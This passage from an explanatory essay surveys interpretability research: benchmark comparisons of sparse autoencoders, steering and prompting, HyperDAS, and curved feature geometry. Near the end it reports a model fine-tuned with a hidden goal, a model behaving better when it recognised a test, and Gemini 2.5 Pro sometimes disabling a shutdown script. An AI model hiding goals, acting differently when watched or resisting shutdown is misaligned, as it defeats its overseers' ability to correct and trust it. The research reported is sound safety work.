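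Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled SAE features using the tags people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. On several of the sites' topics, the relabelled features steered about as well as LoRA had in the original study, but not as well as prompting. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler, so any AxBench score depends partly on the choice of concepts.

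Supervised steering now scores higher than prompting. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt such as "be sycophantic" changes the hidden states strongly at some words and hardly at all at others, whereas common steering methods add the same vector at every word. They trained a method to imitate the prompt's effect in every layer, varying its strength from word to word. It scored 0.871 against prompting's 0.731 on the 2B model, and 1.120 against 1.075 on the 9B model. HyperSteer, an earlier method in which a second network computes how to steer from a written instruction, had already scored slightly higher than prompting on both models.

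These results weaken the claim that nothing beats a prompt, but much of Geiger's point that steering takes more work than prompting still holds. The new method needs training examples for every concept, while a prompt needs one sentence. Its gain on AxBench came from expressing the concept more strongly, and on the 2B model its answers became less relevant to the question. On a different test, which asked for particular output formats, it did not consistently beat prompting, but using both together worked better. With Gemma 2 9B, a prompt alone met the format requirement 86% of the time, and a prompt plus a single-layer version of the new steering method met it 93% of the time. This may begin to answer Geiger's question about when steering is worth using.

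AxBench scores from different studies are hard to compare. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), LoRA scored 0.914 on the 2B model, far above the 0.64 that Wu and colleagues had reported. The new study used shorter answers and different instructions, and according to the paper, its scores cannot be compared with those on the leaderboard.

### Useful methods that explain little

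The methods that did best on AxBench would not necessarily do well on RAVEL or MIB. A prompt can make a model talk about bridges, but it doesn't identify any part of the hidden state, so it can't be tested for faithfulness. The linear probe did well at detection and very badly at steering. This fits Geiger's argument that information in a hidden state doesn't necessarily affect what the model does, although a direction that steers badly might still affect the model's behavior in some narrower task.

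Heyman and Vandeputte found that faithfulness and usefulness can even conflict. In the format test, they trained the single-layer version of their method either to reproduce the hidden states that a prompt causes or only to produce the right text. With Gemma 2 9B, the version trained to reproduce hidden states met the requirement 48% of the time, while the version trained on text alone met it 66% of the time. In another experiment, on sycophancy, single-layer steering left the hidden states at the steered layer further from those a prompt produces than they were without steering, though later layers partly corrected this.

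A high AxBench score is therefore weak evidence that a method has found how the model represents a concept, and the SAE's low score is weak evidence that its features are meaningless. RAVEL and MIB provide better evidence on that question, and the SAEs did poorly on those benchmarks too.

### When the criterion itself is wrong

Fixing a criterion in advance helps only if the criterion measures the right thing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them.

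One of the two, spurious correlation removal, uses a probe trained on biased data, such as biographies in which every doctor is a man. The researcher deletes the SAE features most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. In the other, targeted probe perturbation, the researcher deletes the features that matter most to a probe for one profession and checks that probes for other professions still work. When Chanin deleted 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. The spurious correlation removal score also fell for two of four SAEs when he deleted the usual ten features.

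Random variation was also a problem. With 50 features deleted, one widely used SAE averaged 0.094 on the second measure, and the scores of two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by 0.083 before a researcher could be confident that the difference was real. A researcher who had committed to either measure in advance, as Geiger recommends, could have followed the plan and still picked the worse SAE.

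In the audit, RAVEL's combined score barely differed between repeated runs on the same SAE, and it was one of only seven measures out of 34 that could reliably tell apart four similar versions of an SAE. But Chanin could not check whether the score tracks the true quality of an SAE, because that check used artificial data with known features, and RAVEL needs a real language model that knows facts about real things.

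The audit did not cover AxBench, where the larger gaps are unlikely to be noise. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, the uncertainty in the difference between two methods over 500 concepts was about ±0.025, while prompting beat the SAE by 0.73. A biased judge would be more worrying than noise. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that clearly contained the concept but got 0 for it from the judge. Under the harmonic mean, that single mistake makes the answer's overall score 0. They also asked a small group of students to rate answers. The students were somewhat more generous than the judge, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured particular methods.

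The groups behind RAVEL, AxBench and MIB all include people who developed DAS or ReFT-r1, and those methods did well on the benchmarks. This overlap doesn't make the results wrong, and AxBench reported that a plain prompt beat its own new method. But it is a reason to give extra weight to results from outsiders, such as Heyman and Vandeputte.

A more basic limit is that all three benchmarks can only score a method on finding things that someone has already decided to look for, such as "continent" or "answer position". *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises AxBench's list of concepts because it comes from SAE features, which are often very specific and follow no overall scheme. A better list would make the comparison fairer, but it would not remove this limit. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised methods need the concept to be specified beforehand, while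 an SAE does not. But an SAE would not rank any higher on these benchmarks for finding something important that isn't on their lists.

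## Sparse autoencoders, unknown concepts and AI safety

Geiger argued against SAEs before AxBench and MIB came out, mostly on grounds other than benchmark scores. In the 2024 talk, Geiger called it "really insane" to seek a mechanistic understanding of a network through an SAE trained only on the network's ordinary hidden states, and compared this to doing science without experiments. An SAE's training objective does not depend on what the network later does with those states.

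In the addition network from the first section, a spare neuron holds a copy of z and has no effect on the output. An SAE is still trained to reconstruct that neuron's value, and its reconstruction loss penalizes an error there as much as an equal error in a neuron that the network uses.

An audience member objected that observing is as good as intervening when researchers can measure every variable, as they can in a neural network. Geiger replied that the training data for SAEs leave out what happens after someone changes a hidden state. In some networks, measuring every variable also isn't enough. In Makelov's small example, two neurons always hold the same value, so researchers have to change one of them to learn which one drives the output.

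Geiger also argues that to check whether an SAE feature carries a city's country, a researcher needs pairs of prompts and the answer expected after each swap, and that DAS can train on the same data to find a better feature. Geiger therefore predicted that SAEs would "basically never" supply features for critical uses.

Geiger also objected that an SAE divides hidden states by the same fixed rule regardless of the surrounding text. This objection is weaker because the hidden state reflects the surrounding text, so different features can be active in different contexts. A fixed rule would fail if the same direction meant different things in different contexts, but Geiger gave no example of that in the talk.

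### An early test on GPT-2

A month earlier, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested four public SAEs on part of RAVEL in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. They used 40 cities for which GPT-2 Small gave the correct country and continent, and trained a filter to select the features that carried one fact but not the other. When the target was the country, the best SAE scored 73% in layer 1, compared with 71% for neurons and 94% for DAS. The other SAEs scored between 43% and 59%.

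The best SAE only matched a poor baseline. The filter selected 89% of the neurons to change the country, and the model still gave the original continent after only 46% of the swaps.

Two of the SAEs complicate Geiger's argument about interventions. They were also trained to minimise changes in the model's output when their reconstruction replaced the real hidden state. That replacement is an intervention, yet both SAEs did worse than neurons. Learning from interventions may not help much unless the training data also specify what each intervention should do, as they do for DAS. The test was small and used a weak model, but MIB later found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B.

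### HyperDAS

Geiger's alternative was to train interpretability tools on interventional data. The abstract of another talk, *The Current State of Interpretability and Ideas for Scaling Up* (Geiger, 2024), defines such data as hidden states recorded after an intervention. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which has Geiger as joint last author, presents a method that learns from the results of interventions at scale.

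HyperDAS trains a second network to choose which word's hidden state to change. In ordinary DAS, a person makes that choice. Suppose the concept is "the country of a city", the base text is "Vienna is in" and the source text is "I love Paris". The second network takes the concept's description and the language model's hidden states for both texts as input. It then picks a token (a word or piece of a word) in each text, here "nna" and "Paris".

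HyperDAS also chooses a subspace, starting from a set of perpendicular directions. It turns the concept's description into a vector v and reflects the directions using the matrix H = I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv), where I is the identity matrix. A reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the directions stay perpendicular but point somewhere different for each concept. HyperDAS then copies the values in that subspace from "Paris" into "nna", and training rewards it if the language model answers France.

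On RAVEL, with Llama 3 8B, HyperDAS scored 84.7%, against 76.0% for the version of DAS that also learns to leave other facts unchanged. HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation. The 84.7% came from training a separate HyperDAS for each kind of entity, while a single one for all five kinds scored 80.7%.

Sun and colleagues worried that such a powerful tool could get the right answers without finding where the model stores a fact. For instance, the tool could check whether the question was about the target fact and intervene only then, so they hid that information from it. They also required it to match tokens one to one in the final test, because some versions had learned to blend many hidden states, which is closer to steering.

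For city names of three tokens, the best version of the tool usually read a fact from the last token and wrote it to the one before. This leaves some doubt, because if a model stores a fact in one place, the tool should read and write it there. A version designed to treat both texts alike averaged 76.9%, barely above the older method, although most of its shortfall came from verbs.

HyperDAS also needs someone to describe the concept and supply the right answers, so it can't replace an SAE when nobody knows what to look for.

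### Concepts nobody thought to look for

Geiger conceded in the 2024 talk that SAEs, because they learn without labels, might "come up with a feature we haven't thought of". This matters for safety, since an auditor can't write training examples for a goal that nobody knows the model has.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, base their defence of SAEs on this point. They argue that SAEs have done poorly on tasks where the researcher names the concept at the start, such as detecting it or steering towards it, and well on tasks where the goal is to find the concept. In one such task, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, selected the features that predicted how many readers engaged, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for ideas directly. A similar study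 of the human ratings used to train chatbots found that raters often preferred toxic responses.

Another success comes from Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic, who used a method closely related to SAEs to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended with that word. Interventions supported the idea that the model had planned the rhyme. This use of SAEs is compatible with Geiger's approach, since the feature suggested a hypothesis that the researchers then tested causally.

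Peng and colleagues add that unreliable features can still be useful for discovery. If an SAE feature leads researchers to suspect that surprising headlines get more clicks, they can label headlines for surprise themselves and stop using the SAE. A detector built on the same feature would continue to repeat the feature's errors.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests, a task with direct safety value. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B and tested them on new datasets that included unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). They had hoped that a probe using only a few SAE features would ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so generalise better.

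An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new data. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original hidden state, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

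The SAE did unexpectedly help the team find and correct formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team decided to give SAE research lower priority but did not call SAEs useless.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explained the team's wider change of strategy that December. It describes SAEs as powerful for unsupervised discovery but says researchers with a clear target do better to build a dataset for it, which is close to what Geiger had said a year earlier. One of the successes it lists is a 2025 Anthropic audit. Researchers had fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and SAEs helped colleagues who didn't know the goal uncover it.

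The audit is the most safety-relevant example of discovery here, but succeeding with an SAE doesn't show that the task needed one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs initially looked promising for spotting accidental correlations and poor-quality data, but they then got similar results with simpler methods. These are discovery tasks too, so the distinction between known and unknown concepts doesn't fully explain when SAEs do better than other methods.

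### Comparing SAEs with random directions

A more basic doubt is whether SAEs learn the network's features at all. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues simulated hidden states from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and others very rare. Three of the four types of SAE they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%.

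The SAEs found almost only the most common features. This is a problem for the argument from discovery, because an SAE could miss a hidden goal that is rarely active. However, real networks may not store features the way the simulation did.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real language models while holding some parts at or near random values. In one version the directions never changed. In another, each could turn up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which left room for some learning.

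| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact, tested with RAVEL | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard measures can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. This limitation also applies to RAVEL. A researcher choosing from tens of thousands of directions may be able to assemble a useful set even if few of the directions match the network's own features.

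### Curved structures in fragments

By 2026, Geiger and colleagues at Goodfire were attributing some SAE failures to the shape of what SAEs have to represent. Goodfire's May post *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a language model whose hidden states arrange words along a curve by how well they rhyme with "-ore". "Door" is at one end, "car" is further along and "wire" is at the other end. The SAE features that rebuild this curve have labels such as words beginning with "Hor", the word "Corporate" and human evolutionary history, but none of the labels mentions rhyme. Goodfire still calls SAEs "valuable tools despite their limitations", especially for breaking a model into features at scale without labelled data.

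A second post that month, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, also lists Geiger as an author and describes three ways an SAE can represent a curve. It can use a few shared directions as coordinates for the whole curve, or it can give each point its own feature, which Goodfire calls shattering. Dilution is in between, with many features covering overlapping stretches of the curve. For example, one feature covers the cold end of a temperature curve and another covers the hot end.

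*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives the evidence behind that post. Geiger is one of its senior authors. The team trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and generally found dilution. On the curve for years, some features activated on every tenth year, tracking the last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

To recover whole curves, the researchers grouped features by when they are active. Two features on the same curve may rarely be active together, just as a text about extreme heat seldom mentions frost, so a search for features that occur together could miss the connection. They used the Ising model from physics, which gives each pair of features i and j a coupling Jᵢⱼ after accounting for how often each is active and for the influence of other features. Features with a positive coupling tend to be active together,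 while with a negative coupling, one tends to be inactive when the other is active. Strong couplings of either sign can place features in the same group.

The method recovered curves for temperature and colour that Bhalla and colleagues already knew about. It also found an unexpected one that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. When they compared ways of grouping features, they used only three known structures with three features each, so it is hard to say how reliably the method works. They call this kind of recovery "a workaround, not a solution", and Goodfire says it is developing new methods to find curves directly.

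Bhalla and colleagues suggest that many negative results reflect a mismatch between single directions and curved structures, not a failure of SAEs themselves. That could explain why steering with one feature often works badly. It explains the results from MIB and DeepMind's probes less well, since SAEs did worse than simpler alternatives there even though many features could be combined. It also doesn't explain why DeepMind's SAE seemed to lose information.

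Geiger's 2024 objection also applies to the new method, because the method groups features using only observed activity. The curve for scientific uncertainty is therefore a hypothesis until someone intervenes on it. Still, Geiger had expected SAEs to be of little use for critical work, and he later helped develop a method that uses them as one step. The 2026 publications are joint work, so they don't show how far his own opinion changed, and the praise in them for unsupervised discovery is compatible with what he had already conceded.

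### From understanding to safety

Geiger has said less about AI safety than about what counts as an explanation. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from advanced AI, partly funded HyperDAS, though its experiments used facts about cities and other entities. In the 2024 talk, Geiger suggested training probes to predict what a model will do, which "could be more relevant in a safety setting" than predicting a property of its input. DeepMind's probe for harmful requests classified the input, but its success suggests that monitoring hidden states with little compute is practical.

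Goodfire's hopes are much broader. In the first of the May posts, it argues that a full understanding of representations and computations would let researchers predict when a model will fail, audit it with confidence and change how it is trained. It describes studying curved structures as a necessary step towards that understanding.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues, including Geiger as last author, took a step in that direction in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026). They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Earlier research had found that the model treats June as 6, adds 4 and represents the numbers on circles. On a circle with a period of 10, for example, 3 and 13 share the same position. The model was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but it did badly on larger sums, so its overall accuracy was only 36.3%.

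Todd and colleagues trained a small set of added weights to move the hidden states closer to ideal, evenly spaced circles, without using the model's answers. This raised accuracy to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers. Both methods used only sums up to 24 for training, while the test included sums up to 96.

In a second task, the model had to work out where to break lines of text. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6, while training the internal geometry reduced it to 7.3.

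The researchers then checked whether the cleaner circles explained the improvement in month arithmetic. They copied the trained model's states on those circles into the original model, and accuracy rose only to 37.3%. Copying its states along the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain. Training towards the circles therefore improved the model largely through changes elsewhere in its hidden states. Todd and colleagues say their results support the earlier accounts of how the model does these tasks, but by Geiger's standard the copying experiment counts against the simplest version of those accounts.

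This is still far from a safety result. The tasks have answers that are easy to check, and earlier research had already identified the target shapes. Nobody has a comparable target shape for honesty or for the absence of a hidden goal. If training on a known circle improves a model mostly through unintended changes, a safety team would need to know what else those changes affect. Todd and colleagues did not test for deception or other dangerous behaviour. They expect the method to be most useful where correct outputs are scarce or hard to specify, as with scientific models trained on biological data.

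DeepMind's pragmatic programme starts from the safety problem instead. Its researchers choose a task that stands in for a goal they care about, try simple methods first and judge progress by results on the task. They cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model released in 2025. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than ordinary steering here. In 2024, Geiger was looking for settings where steering is a better choice than prompting. This may be one, because telling a model that it isn't in a test might make it more suspicious.

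Geiger and the DeepMind team both favour strong baselines and predictions that can fail. But Geiger puts understanding first, while the DeepMind team no longer aims for near-complete reverse-engineering and will use methods that don't look inside the model. For example, the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The experiment tested a causal hypothesis about the model's behaviour, but it didn't show how the network weighs one instruction against another.
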